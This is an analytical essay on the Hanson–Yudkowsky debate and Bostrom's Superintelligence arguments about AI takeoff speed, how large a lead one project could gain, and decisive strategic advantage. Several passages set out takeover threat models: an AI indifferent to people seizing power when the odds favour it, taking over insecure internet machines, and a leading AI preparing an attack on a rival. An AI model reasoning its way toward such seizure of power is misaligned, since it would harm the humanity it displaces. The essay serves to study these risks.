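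Hanson tried to test the idea that changes in how minds work matter most. If it were true, he reasoned, the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth much more than farming or industry did, and the next largest jumps should have coincided with writing and science. But the arrival of humans, farming and industry had brought jumps of roughly similar size. Few early farmers could write, and what scribes wrote did little to improve farming. Hanson thought the industrial revolution probably owed more to networks of specialists than to scientific thinking, which had appeared in many places before without much effect.

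Yudkowsky answered that he was trying to measure how quickly useful designs improve, and that output can be a poor guide to this. In his example, a new breed of wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy may replace the old breed and leave fewer wolves in the forest. He also thought farming had sped up invention indirectly, because surplus food supported cities, and cities supported writing and specialists. These are reasonable answers, but they make his theory harder to check. Hanson told him that if he could not connect his concepts to the historical record, he needed other data for them.

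Hanson's test counts against Yudkowsky's reading of history. It is weaker evidence about an AI that can rewrite its own design, since no past society could do that. However, if nothing like this self-improvement loop has ever existed, we can't use past cases to estimate how strong it will be, which makes Yudkowsky's position less secure as well as harder to refute.

A reader named Phil raised a related problem in the comments on *Hard Takeoff*. Yudkowsky had said that no mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff, but that a self-improving AI would almost certainly either stall or explode. Slow, steady growth would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. Phil asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff if he couldn't predict anything numerically. Yudkowsky replied that one can know an asteroid has only a small target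 to hit without knowing its exact path. He argued that human time scales are a narrow band among all the possible ones, just as temperatures people can live in are rare in the universe. Phil answered that people would build the AI and make its parts, perhaps for years, so it would begin inside that band.

Yudkowsky did concede one point. He had written that economists left the origin of discoveries to other fields, but he withdrew the remark and went to read more after Hanson and another commenter directed him to a literature on that subject, including models in which new ideas come from combining old ones.

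### Returns on reinvested cognitive work

In his 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky framed the question more as an economist would. He asked how much more thinking a mind gets back when it invests its thinking in becoming a better thinker, and what happens when it reinvests the gain. Alexander, who had followed the 2008 debate as a reader, later wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Yudkowsky had concluded that historical comparisons contradict one another too much to settle the matter. Comparing AI to the industrial revolution suggests a slow takeoff, while comparing it to the appearance of human beings suggests a fast one. Yudkowsky therefore asked what each piece of history implied about how much ability a given amount of work produces.

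The report includes a partly fictional argument between Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil about the trend of computer chips doubling in density roughly every year and a half. Yudkowsky asked whether engineers who thought a million times as fast as people do would still need a year and a half to design the next chip. If thinking were the only input, they would need 47 seconds. The trend must therefore depend on how fast engineers think, but factories, materials and experiments would still take time, and beyond some point they would limit how fast chips improved.

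Yudkowsky estimated high returns from self-improvement because he thought most of the gains would come from better algorithms, fewer from larger or faster machines, and far fewer from simply having more machines. An AI can change its algorithms without waiting for a factory to build new hardware. He acknowledged that an AI might already use enormous amounts of hardware and be hard to speed up further.

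In chess, the work needed to improve depends on the method of thinking. A program that searches through possible moves typically needs many times more computing power for each equal gain in its rating. Human players seem to make equal gains from equal amounts of extra study, because they learn patterns that cover a great many positions. If AI research is more like the program's search, each gain will take far more work than the last, but if it is more like the player's study, the work per gain will rise slowly and an AI could speed up as it improved.

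In 2008 Yudkowsky also argued from evolution. As far as he could tell, natural selection had not needed longer and longer for each step from early hominids to modern humans, even though it searches blindly. He inferred that better brain designs do not become steeply harder to find, at least up to the human level. Christiano, who took up the gradualist side years later, answered that natural selection had not favored skill with technology in chimpanzees, so simple changes that would have improved it may never have been made. Engineers who want useful machines would already have made such changes. His point weakens the comparison with AI, and the evolutionary record also stops at the human level, where a foom would begin to matter.

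Suppose that an AI's first 10% improvement in research ability takes it a month, and that each later improvement also adds 10%. The AI works 10% faster after every step, so whether the next step takes more or less time depends on how much harder it is.

If each improvement needs 30% more work than the one before, the process slows until it almost stops. Ten improvements would take almost two years and make the AI about 2.6 times as able. Fifty would make it 117 times as able, but would take more than 1,900 years.

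If each improvement needs only 5% more work than the last, the AI's speed grows faster than the difficulty of its problems. The tenth improvement takes about twenty days, the fiftieth about three, and the hundredth about seven hours. The AI is 117 times as able after twenty months and nearly 14,000 times as able two months after that. Mathematically, it would make infinitely many improvements by the end of the 22nd month, but a real AI would reach some physical limit first.

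The dividing line is at 10% extra work per step, where every improvement takes exactly a month and ability doubles about every seven months. This is Yudkowsky's keyhole, and a system is unlikely to hit it exactly, but a near miss gives much the same result for years. An AI needs a little over five years to become 117 times as able if the extra work is 11% per step, and about three years and four months if it is 9%. The first AI would eventually slow to a crawl and the second would explode, but in the first year an observer could hardly tell them apart. A sudden supply of computing power or a major insight could push either one well away from the line. Yudkowsky expected events like these, which is why he trusted the keyhole argument more than his critics did.

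## 2008 to 2014: Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one project could outrun the world

Foom also requires one project to keep most of the gains to itself, and Hanson doubted this more than he doubted the speed.

### The UberTool plan

In November 2008 Hanson described an imaginary company, UberTool, that had found a set of tools good at improving one another. A better lathe can cut parts for a better drill, which then helps to build a better lathe. UberTool would sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements private, using them to make its own toolmakers more productive until its costs were low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers to think as investors. Success would bring control of most of the world economy, so even a tiny chance of it would justify investing, and he asked what would convince them that the chance was even that large.

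Hanson accepted that tools sometimes improve one another in a burst. But such bursts usually run out quickly, and he thought that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Engelbart came closer to the UberTool plan than anyone else Hanson knew of. In 1962 he saw that computers would be unusually good at helping to improve computers, and he knew in some detail what the tools would look like. In 1968 his team showed the mouse, video conferencing, email and linked documents to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Hanson wrote in *Friendly Teams* that this head start brought Engelbart little power. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see a modern computer would have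 helped Engelbart much, because a tool needs thousands of small insights from a large community of makers and users as well as a few big ones.

### Why the gains might spread

Hanson also listed what determines how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the rest. The gap is smaller when firms buy from one another, since some of the winner's gains go to its suppliers. It is also smaller when information leaks and when firms share standards that let them use what leaks. UberTool would have to buy steel, electricity and computers. Its engineers would change jobs, and its customers would take its products apart. If it sealed itself off to prevent this, it would give up the income from selling its inventions, which is how most inventors pay for their next project.

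Hanson thought the gap between leaders and followers had narrowed over history. One form of life appears to have eliminated all others on Earth, leaving no trace of them. But farming and industry spread with much less inequality between early and late adopters, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

Yudkowsky agreed with every item on the list and added some of his own. He argued that competitors with very different designs will differ more in how well they do. He also argued that although any number of people can use a good design at once, an AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs.

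He also agreed that Engelbart could never have taken over the world, and explained this by where a firm's progress comes from. If a firm makes 1% of the discoveries it uses and gets the rest from outside, a tool that makes its own researchers 50% more productive speeds up its total progress by only 0.5%. After ten years it would be about eighteen days ahead of everyone else. If it made 90% of its discoveries itself, the same tool would put it four and a half years ahead.

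Hanson and Yudkowsky differed over whether any project could come to do nearly all of its own research. Engelbart's failure does not settle that question, because people still had to do the thinking when they used his tools, and nearly all of those people worked outside his project.

### A project that needs nobody else

Hanson thought people habitually overestimate how independent future groups and machines will be. In a 1999 essay, which he reposted during the debate, he suggested that they picture the future as something like our ancestors' small, self-sufficient tribes. Some imagine space colonies that produce almost everything they need. A self-sufficient colony in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier to build, but hardly anybody wants one. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade remain far more capable.

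Yudkowsky had already considered whether nanotechnology could make a group independent in this way, since self-copying machines would get their spare parts from the soil and the air. If a hundred groups were working on such machines, the group that succeeded a week before the others might take over the world. But he argued that it might not, because it would need weapons or some other means of governing, and a week is a short time to design them unless somebody has already published finished designs. Self-copying would also probably develop gradually, with one country's machines making 90% of their own parts while another's made 50%. Nuclear weapons would deter anyone whose machines were still crude. Yudkowsky was therefore willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive without giving any one state a sudden advantage.

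Yudkowsky was more worried about a project that also produced its own researchers, in the form of uploads. Suppose several states have uploads running at 10,000 times human speed, which gives them nearly a year to think in fifty minutes. One state finds a way to make its uploads think 50% faster, fifty minutes before its rivals do. By the time they catch up, its researchers have had about half a year of extra working time, and may have used it to find the next improvement. Today a laboratory that invents a 50% better battery still has to get a factory built, and usually nothing comes of it. Yudkowsky did not expect this scenario to happen, since he thought somebody would build a dangerous AI first. He used it to argue that races become less stable as each competitor makes more of what it needs, even if all of them start level.

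In the comments on his reposted essay, Hanson argued that automation need not make production local. Each group could automate one part of the work and ship the results to the others. Yudkowsky pointed out that an ordinary computer does nearly all its own calculating, even though sending data to a distant specialised machine costs almost nothing. Hanson thought that both ways of working suited present conditions, and that nobody knew which one future conditions would favour.

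### Content or architecture

Whether an AI could advance without the rest of the world depends on what makes a mind capable. If a mind has a thousand specialised parts, all equally important, a team that makes one part twice as good raises the average by a tenth of one percent, and would need many years, or many other teams, to improve the rest. But a team that finds a better way for every part to learn might double the whole mind's ability at once. Hanson thought real minds were like the first case. In his view, "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, which takes a great deal of knowledge and many well-made parts. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into architecture, the basic way a mind works, could matter far more than accumulated knowledge and parts.

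Yudkowsky's main example from nature was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. They share about 95% of their DNA, and their brains have a similar general layout. A human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size, yet three or four chimpanzees together cannot do what one person can. This suggested to him that a fairly small change in design had produced an enormous change in ability, though he called it only a light suggestion because the two lines have been separate long enough to collect many changes.

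In Hanson's account, the parts of our brains are not very different from those of other primates, but they differ enough to let people pass on what they learn. A woman who knows which berries are poisonous can tell her children, and after a few hundred generations the tribe knows far more than any one member could have found out. On this reading, the change in the brain mattered because it let a great many people accumulate knowledge. That weakens the comparison with a foom, in which one machine would have to accumulate it all within weeks. However, people have already written most of that knowledge down, and an AI could read it much faster than any tribe could gather it. Its rivals could read the same books, so this supports the case for speed more than the case for a single winner.

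Both men also drew lessons from Cyc, Lenat's hand-entered database of common knowledge. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha held that content was the bottleneck in AI, and they changed Cyc's design only when the content required it. Hanson thought Cyc had no equal in size, scope and integration. If knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed, he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge. He added that if researchers had overrated architecture, a foom that depended on better architecture was less plausible.

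Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string of letters to test what the program could still do. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would play just as well as before. Cyc might still be able to count and check simple logic, but its statements about Paris or France would be strings attached to other strings. He said he would not fear Cyc even with a million programmers and a computer the size of the moon. Hanson called the test unfair, because replacing every word a person heard or spoke would also leave that person unable to hold a conversation.

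Hanson was right that conversation depends on shared words. But someone who lost those words could still find the kitchen and cook an egg, whereas Cyc had no other abilities, and Hanson granted that conversation is a limited ability. Yudkowsky's criticism of Cyc is therefore strong. It shows that sentences typed in by people are a poor form of content, but it doesn't refute the view that minds consist mostly of content. A machine that learned a million facts and skills for itself might still owe most of its ability to them.

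Hanson drew his evidence from his years as an AI researcher, when he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. Researchers mostly rediscovered variations on what others had already found, and most advances in software seemed to depend on cheaper hardware rather than clever ideas. Yudkowsky could answer that all the architectures of that period were poor, so comparing them reveals little about a good one. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't give an example from the history of computing to support his claim.

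In 2010 Hanson made the same point about cities. The land in and around New York, an area equal to a square 52 miles on each side, was worth about $28 trillion in 2006, chiefly because of how the city brings people together. Nobody fully understands why cities work. If a group of geniuses discovered a deep theory of cities, they might build a far better one, attract everybody to it and use the profits to conquer the world. Hanson thought nobody worries about this because a good city, like a good mind, depends on getting many details right. The comparison depends on minds resembling cities, which Yudkowsky denied. Still, it shows that something can be immensely valuable without containing a secret for one team to find.

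### Whether AIs could trade what they learn

Even if minds consist mostly of content, one project can outrun the rest when nobody can use anyone else's content. Yudkowsky argued that AI was close to this situation in 2008. Someone writing a chess program could buy a database of past games, but could not buy another program's understanding of chess and plug it in. Two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it and build further ideas on that concept, so they would in effect think in different languages. This mismatch would arise even if they ran the same code, and would be much worse if their architectures differed. Improvements to an AI's code would be even harder to share. It would be easier for each AI to do its own learning, so its gains would not spread to the others.

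He also doubted that many specialised AIs could together match people, because human skills draw on the same underlying abilities, such as forming hypotheses and planning far ahead. He compared an AI that could do a biologist's research and nothing else to a global economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

Hanson agreed that software is fragile and depends on its context. He wrote that much innovation consists of adapting an existing part to work in a slightly different setting. But he saw this as a reason progress needs many firms, since a single project would have to adapt thousands of good parts on its own. The difficulty of copying supports both arguments, because it keeps rivals from using the leader's discoveries and the leader from using theirs. Which effect is larger depends on how much the leader can discover alone, which is part of the dispute over content and architecture.

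Yudkowsky then supposed he was wrong, and that AIs of different designs could trade ideas and improve together, with none in front. He thought people would still be in danger. People could not install the improvements in themselves, because nobody designed the human brain for upgrades, and AIs would have little reason to hire such slow and unreliable partners. The AIs might reach a compromise among themselves and use up the living world for their own purposes. This objection to relying on a balance of power among AIs does not depend on foom, but it assumes that most of the AIs are indifferent to people.

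At the end of November 2008 Hanson summed up his doubts. He agreed that a mind's architecture can affect how fast it grows. He also agreed that if one AI could suddenly take over, and nobody could stop others from trying to build it, the only reasonable course was to be first with an AI whose goals one really knew. He found it hardest to believe that an AI could double its ability in about an hour, a time so much shorter than one team's usual lead over another that no competitor could react. He doubted, too, that people would soon find an architecture good enough to make this possible. He asked whether its makers could slow such an AI as it neared human level to see what it wanted, and whether fast emulated human minds could watch over it.

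### Expecting a war can start one

In another of Yudkowsky's stories, the first state with working uploads is only a day ahead of the others but can use that day to pull far in front. Hanson objected that talking about technology in this way could do harm. In *Total Tech Wars*, he wrote that people who believe the other side will accept only total victory conclude that they must never cooperate with it and can allow little luxury or dissent at home. He argued that such a war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does.

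Suppose two countries are both working on brain emulation, and each would profit from selling its results to the other. One country's leaders decide that whoever finishes first will rule the world, so they stop the sales, classify the research and send foreign scientists home. Even if the other country's leaders thought this theory absurd, they now face a rival preparing to dominate them, and the safe response is to do the same.

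Hanson allowed that a new technology could make one group enormously rich. A group might, for example, find the last missing piece of brain emulation when computers were already cheap enough to run emulated workers for far less than human wages. But he argued that most conflicts in modern societies happen within a system of peace and property, where the winner rarely does others much harm. He also pointed to the many wasteful projects governments had begun because they thought their region had to win some race. He asked people not to discuss a technology in ways that others could reasonably take as a sign they meant to fight over it.

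Yudkowsky disliked the phrase "total tech war", which he thought might itself provoke violence. He used "winner-take-all" to describe a technology, not anyone's intentions. He distinguished three kinds of technological landscape by whether sharing prevents one project from dominating.

| Landscape | If projects keep their technology to themselves | If projects share their technology |
|---|---|---|
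| Smooth | No project dominates | No project dominates |
| Steep | One project pulls ahead through compound growth and dominates | The leader makes only a small part of the progress and cannot dominate |
| With cliffs | One project dominates | One project may still dominate, by making the next big discovery itself or by leaving the exchange |

Yudkowsky argued that expecting a single winner can bring one about only in a steep landscape. He thought the landscape was probably steep for nanotechnology and had cliffs for AI. Hanson replied that this would make AI far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology, so the claim needed a very good argument, and he had not yet seen one.

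Yudkowsky argued that an AI far more powerful than its rivals would have little reason to hold back. He imagined one that did not care about people and had got nanotechnology before anyone else. If it shared its technology and traded, it might get 10 units of whatever it wanted, and if it took over, it would get 1,000. Even if a failed attempt left it with nothing, the AI would do better to attack whenever its chance of success was above 1%. An AI with other goals might not want to kill, rule or rob anyone, even with the same power, so Yudkowsky thought the design of the first powerful AI's goals would decide the future. He did not think good intentions were enough. If programmers trained an AI to value happiness by showing it pictures of smiling people, he expected it to fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

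Yudkowsky also found a future without a singleton abhorrent. Powers that could attack one another would spend much of their wealth on defence, and nobody could stop an owner from running captive minds to torture them. If no AI could pull ahead, he would still want a common authority, perhaps one in which a majority vote of uploads controlled the basic rules. Hanson agreed that a singleton might be desirable if people could choose its kind, but he feared the war that creating one might require.

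Asked what he would do if large local jumps were real, Hanson said that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition. But announcing a plan to build an AI that would take over the world sounded to him like a declaration of war. Yudkowsky replied that he cooperated with the world every time he went to a supermarket, and that his project had not yet stabbed anyone in the throat. Hanson answered that such announcements might provoke serious conflict for nothing if new AIs could not take over easily.

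Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions were less opposed than they sounded. Hanson warned that frightened rivals can do great damage, which holds whether or not AI has cliffs. Yudkowsky's concern with goals makes sense to anyone who thinks cliffs are possible, even if unlikely. They disagreed about how likely a cliff has to be before ignoring it is more dangerous than talking about it.

### The 2011 debate and Hanson's reply to Bostrom

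In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same themes live at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Hanson wrote that he objected to one of its main premises for the same reason he had always objected to Yudkowsky's views, and that Bostrom hardly mentioned the issue in 300 pages.

Bostrom considered a project that starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources and, in the fast case, becomes more capable than everyone else combined within days. Hanson asked what could give it such an advantage when the rest of the world was already trying as hard as it could to improve software. Better software may well make it easier to write still better software, but this is also true outside the project. He also did not think that a team could get far ahead by specialising in the theory of learning. It would have to be better at hundreds of particular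 kinds of learning, and he did not expect a general theory to make it so.

Hanson compared the idea that one project could outrun the world to a mistake someone might have made in the year 1000. A person who had heard that something called industry was coming, and that it would involve coal and iron, might have imagined a blacksmith forging an industry for himself and waving it in the town square while everyone bowed. But industry turned out to need thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

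Hanson made one exception, for brain emulation. An emulation that almost works is of little use, so the last improvement could bring a sudden gain to whoever made it. His argument therefore applies only to technologies that become useful a little at a time, as software usually does. If an AI needed one more component before it could do research at all, finding that component would resemble completing an emulation, and Hanson's objection would be much weaker. Yudkowsky expected a jump of this kind once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. Hanson saw no reason to think such a component existed.

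### What each view implies about publishing AI research

The debate was not about publication policy, so its implications for openness are mostly inferred. Hanson advised anyone who feared that one competitor would dominate the rest to encourage whatever narrows the gap between them, including leaks and shared standards. Publishing research has much the same effect as a leak, so by his reasoning openness would help. But it would not be very important. If ability comes from thousands of small improvements, one paper changes little, and most discoveries will spread anyway as firms sell products and engineers change jobs. A laboratory that kept its work secret would mainly slow itself down. Publication would matter more in the exceptional case of emulation, where a single missing piece might make one group suddenly powerful.

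If Yudkowsky was right about cliffs, publication could do harm. Suppose ten projects share everything for five years, then one finds the missing insight and tells nobody. The other nine are only one step behind, but they may never get the chance to take it. He had raised a similar problem with uploads, where a state could publish its methods to give everyone else a chance, but would have to trust that none of the others was holding back a trick of its own. Sharing would also have brought the most careless project as close to the cliff as the most careful one, and left the careful one with no lead in which to get its AI's goals right. On this view, a laboratory should publish what it learns about giving an AI good goals, since whoever comes first will need it, and keep secret any insight that might make an AI much more capable.

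Openness would matter most in a steep landscape, where a project can come to dominate only if it keeps its discoveries to itself. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology fit this description but AI did not, and Hanson saw no good reason to think AI was much more winner-take-all than earlier technologies.

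## 2014: Bostrom on takeoff speed, lead and decisive advantage

Hanson complained that Bostrom had hardly defended the idea of one project outpacing the rest of the world. Bostrom (2014) came closest to defending it in two chapters of *Superintelligence*, where he asked how long a takeoff would last and how many projects would still be in contention at the end.

### Three speeds

In Bostrom's account, a takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult who has the books, tools and computers that people in rich countries had in 2014. It ends when the machine is vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. In between, the machine may pass what he called the crossover, after which most of its improvement comes from its own work. The length of a takeoff is a separate question from its date, so someone could expect no human-level machine before 2100 and still expect the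 takeoff to last only a weekend.

A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Governments would have time to negotiate treaties, train experts and try different policies, and better ideas would replace most of the plans people had made beforehand. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People could use existing institutions but could not build new ones, and a government might keep the takeoff secret. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and people could do little except carry out a plan they had already prepared, like a president opening the nuclear briefcase. These boundaries are loose, since one chapter later Bostrom let a fast takeoff last weeks and a slow one begin at "many years".

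Bostrom acknowledged that nothing like a fast or moderate takeoff had ever happened. Farming took centuries or millennia to transform the world, and industry took decades or centuries. He still thought a slow takeoff was improbable.

### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's reasoning starts from a simple relation:

dI/dt = O / R

Here, I is the system's intelligence, t is time, and dI/dt is the rate at which intelligence rises. O is optimization power, the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. R is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. If two equally good teams put the same effort into two programs and one program improves half as fast as the other, it has twice the recalcitrance.

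Nobody has a unit for any of these quantities, so Bostrom called the relation qualitative. It is also true by definition, since recalcitrance is whatever value makes the two sides equal. His argument about takeoff speed therefore depends on what he could show about effort and recalcitrance near human level.

Recalcitrance often rises as a project goes on, because people make the easy improvements first, but it can also fall. In a jigsaw puzzle, the edges are easy and the middle is hard, but the last few pieces go in quickly because there are few places left to try.

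Effort comes from the system itself, the project's staff, and any outside work the project can use, such as faster chips and published methods. Bostrom expected effort to grow once a machine reached human level, because the project would attract money and talent. If the project's results were public, outsiders might also contribute more, although some would be working for rivals. After the crossover, each gain in the machine's ability also adds to the effort that improves it.

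### Two cases with solutions

Suppose recalcitrance stays at a constant k and the machine supplies all the effort, so that O = I. Then dI/dt = I/k, so I = Ae^(t/k), where A is the starting level. Intelligence doubles every 0.69k, which is about seven months if k is ten months and about seven years if k is ten years. Exponential growth can therefore be slow. Bostrom thought the doubling time might be seconds in some cases where only software had to change, and longer where somebody had to build new machines.

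If recalcitrance falls as the machine improves, so that R = 1/I, then dI/dt = I², and the solution is I = A/(1 − At). The denominator reaches zero when t = 1/A, so intelligence becomes infinite after a finite time. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next takes three months and the one after that six weeks, so in this model infinitely many doublings fit into a year.

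In Bostrom's own example, people keep working on the system as it improves. He supposed that a constant human effort, c, doubles the system's ability, I, every 18 months. Because the same effort produces larger and larger gains, recalcitrance falls as 1/I. When the machine's own effort equals the human effort, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. The machine is a thousand times as able just under 18 months after the two efforts are equal, and at 18 months the formula gives infinity.

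The weak point is the assumption that constant effort produced the doubling. Bostrom based the figure of 18 months on past improvements in computer chips and software, but the chip industry had kept hiring more people and building more expensive factories. He acknowledged this in an endnote but thought 18 months might still be about right per unit of effort once software was included. If effort had instead doubled along with performance, the same record would imply constant recalcitrance, and the equation would give steady exponential growth. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence, the machine would gain the same amount every month, and its tenth doubling would take 512 times as long as its first.

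### Why recalcitrance might be low near human level

Bostrom gave several reasons to think that a machine would become easier to improve at about the point where it matched people.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, researchers had everything except a single insight, and when somebody found it, the machine could jump from below human level to far above. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* called this grossly implausible, since AI had advanced slowly but steadily for sixty years and human intelligence has many parts. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* added that one could tell the same story about any project, and that a late insight rarely has such an effect on a large scale. Both objections make the jump unlikely but don't rule it out, and Bostrom had claimed only that it could happen.

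He also thought that progress might be hard to see. A program might answer each question with either a stock of special tricks or a general reasoner, whichever gives the better answer. The reasoner could improve for years without observers noticing, because the tricks would still give better answers. Once the reasoner overtook the tricks, the whole program would start improving quickly. Bostrom quoted a similar point from Yudkowsky, that people see an enormous gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein, although it is small compared with the gap between either of them and a mouse. An AI might therefore seem stupid for decades and then pass both within a month.

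The same participant objected that these two cases show only how people could mistake low recalcitrance for high, because improvement does not get easier at human level in either case. That is correct, but governments and rival projects would still have less warning if progress toward human level were hidden.

Bostrom's most concrete reasons concerned what he called overhangs, which are resources that already exist when a machine becomes able to use them. He imagined a machine that understood what it read as well as a ten-year-old does, but read as fast as TextRunner, a University of Washington program that worked with 500 million web pages. It could master the Library of Congress within a few weeks. The reading group asked why such a machine would not have read all this while it was learning to read. One participant suggested that weaker machines might be unable to read at all, but admitted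 that the sudden change would then need explaining. The group's objection has held up well, since developers trained language models on much of the public web long before the models could match people at most tasks.

The other overhang was in hardware. If the first human-level program ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much computing power. But a project that could gain so much for so little money would probably have bought the computers earlier. Bostrom conceded that the first such program might need an expensive supercomputer, which nobody could scale up cheaply. His argument is stronger if creating the program takes far more computing power than running it, because the project could then run many copies on the computers it already had.

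Bostrom expected recalcitrance to drop sharply after the first brain emulation, because making it would require advanced scanning equipment, whereas improving it would mostly mean changing software. He expected recalcitrance to rise again as programmers used up the easy improvements. The reading group questioned the drop, since the problems before the first emulation may look larger only because people know them better and have divided them into many parts.

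Bostrom thought that even constant or slightly rising recalcitrance could allow a fast or moderate takeoff if effort grew quickly enough. The reading-group critic replied that projects often attract more effort without coming to rival the rest of the world, and that Bostrom had given no numbers to suggest that AI would be different. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because Bostrom's definition of the crossover counted only the outside work that goes into the particular system. A machine could therefore pass the crossover while doing a thousandth of the world's AI research, with the rest going into other people's machines. The crossover would speed up that machine's improvement but would not mean that one project had outgrown its rivals, some of which might be passing crossovers of their own.

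The critique also dismissed a takeoff within hours or days as absurd, because science and engineering do not move that fast. This argument is persuasive for anything that needs experiments or new factories, but less so for a program testing small changes to its own code. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked more likely than a slow one, though he could not rule out a slow one.

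### From speed to the number of winners

Bostrom thought a fast takeoff would almost certainly produce one winner, a slow takeoff would probably produce several, and a moderate takeoff could go either way.

The size of the lead also depends on how easily followers can copy the leader. Bostrom compared the leader to a racing cyclist who rides into the wind while the others shelter behind. A cyclist who drops too far back loses that shelter, and likewise a project that falls too far behind may lack the technology it needs to use the leader's discoveries. An AI might also keep secrets better than a company, since none of its parts would leave for a competitor or accept a bribe. But Bostrom noted that a thief could steal a whole AI on a memory device.

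Bostrom imagined a one-year takeoff in which the leading project starts six months before its competitor. Each project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, with time to disable its competitor. The result depends on most of the acceleration coming late. If both projects improved at a steady rate, the follower would be halfway through when the leader finished.

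### Six technology races

To estimate how large a lead to expect, Bostrom looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
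| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile, deployed | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

All six lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, which fits Bostrom's view that the outcome is uncertain only in a moderate takeoff. He considered a lag of a few months to a few years typical.

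The lags depend on which events one counts. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion reactions in 1953 and one that got most of its power from fusion in 1955. The 36-month lag runs to the 1955 test, and the lag to the 1953 test would be about nine months. Bostrom's missile dates are for deployment. According to the timeline in *Are you really in a race?*, the first successful Soviet test of an intercontinental missile was on 26 August 1957, before any successful American one, so counting tests would change which country came first as well as the lag.

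The races may also be poor guides to AI, because each needed rockets, reactors or enriched uranium, whereas an AI project might need only an idea that its rivals lack. Bostrom thought mathematical discoveries might be a closer comparison. By the early 1970s, British government cryptographers knew two methods of public-key encryption (ways for strangers to communicate secretly) that academics discovered in 1976 and 1978. The academics were years behind but did not know they had rivals. But Ord (2022) pointed out in *Lessons from the development of the atomic bomb* that scientists in several countries knew in advance what an atomic bomb might mean. Bostrom thought that intelligence agencies might miss a coming breakthrough in AI, in which case nobody would be hurrying to catch up.

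Even a fair estimate of the lag would not settle how much it mattered. Shulman (2011) compared an AI race with the nuclear one and suggested that small differences in research progress might produce massive military disparities in an intelligence explosion. A four-year lag in AI might therefore be much harder to survive than the four years the Soviet Union spent without a bomb after the United States had one.

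Bostrom added that more competitors should mean a smaller gap between the first and the second, but the gap shrinks slowly. For example, if finishing times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of a year, the expected gap is about thirteen and a half months with two projects, between six and seven months with ten, and still about four months with a hundred. If publishing research brought ninety more serious projects into a race of ten, it would take only about two months off the leader's expected lead, unless it also made the projects more alike.

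### What sixteen weeks are worth

In this illustration, whose numbers are not Bostrom's, two projects follow the same curve 16 weeks apart, and capability doubles at regular intervals. The leader's capability is then the follower's times 2 to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time.

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in 16 weeks | Leader's capability relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|
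| Two years | 0.15 | 1.1 |
| 16 weeks | 1 | 2 |
| Four weeks | 4 | 16 |
| Two weeks | 8 | 256 |

The lead is 16 weeks in every row, but it gives the leader a tenth more capability than the follower in the first row and 256 times as much in the last. The ratio stays constant if the doubling time does, but it grows if the doubling time shortens, as in Bostrom's second equation, even though the lead is still 16 weeks.

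This explains how a modest lead could become overwhelming, but the ratio compares the leader only with the second project, so Christiano's point that the world's armies might still be stronger applies here too. Capability is also not the same as power. An AI might design an excellent weapon in an afternoon, but building it might take a year, and the follower's AI would improve in the meantime.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built this delay into a simple model of two AIs. When its takeoff ends, the leader starts preparing an attack and the follower, after its own takeoff, starts preparing a defence. A single winner emerges if the attack takes less time to prepare than the lag plus the time needed to prepare the defence. With a lag of 16 weeks and a defence that takes four, the leader wins if it can be ready to attack within 20 weeks. If it needs 30, the follower has its defence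 ready ten weeks before the attack.

The length of the takeoff cancels out of this condition because both AIs take equally long over it. Speed, which mattered most to Bostrom, can still affect the outcome by shortening the time needed to prepare an attack. An AI that has become superintelligent may need only days, and a follower 16 weeks behind would then be far too late. The model also assumes that an attack always succeeds against an undefended rival and always fails against a defended one. Real defences are less reliable, and a country that had lost half its missiles could still retaliate with the rest.

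### How small the winner could be

Bostrom distinguished the people who build a system from the people who decide what happens to it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and building operators. The American government controlled it and answered to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults. Both groups might be far smaller for an AI project.

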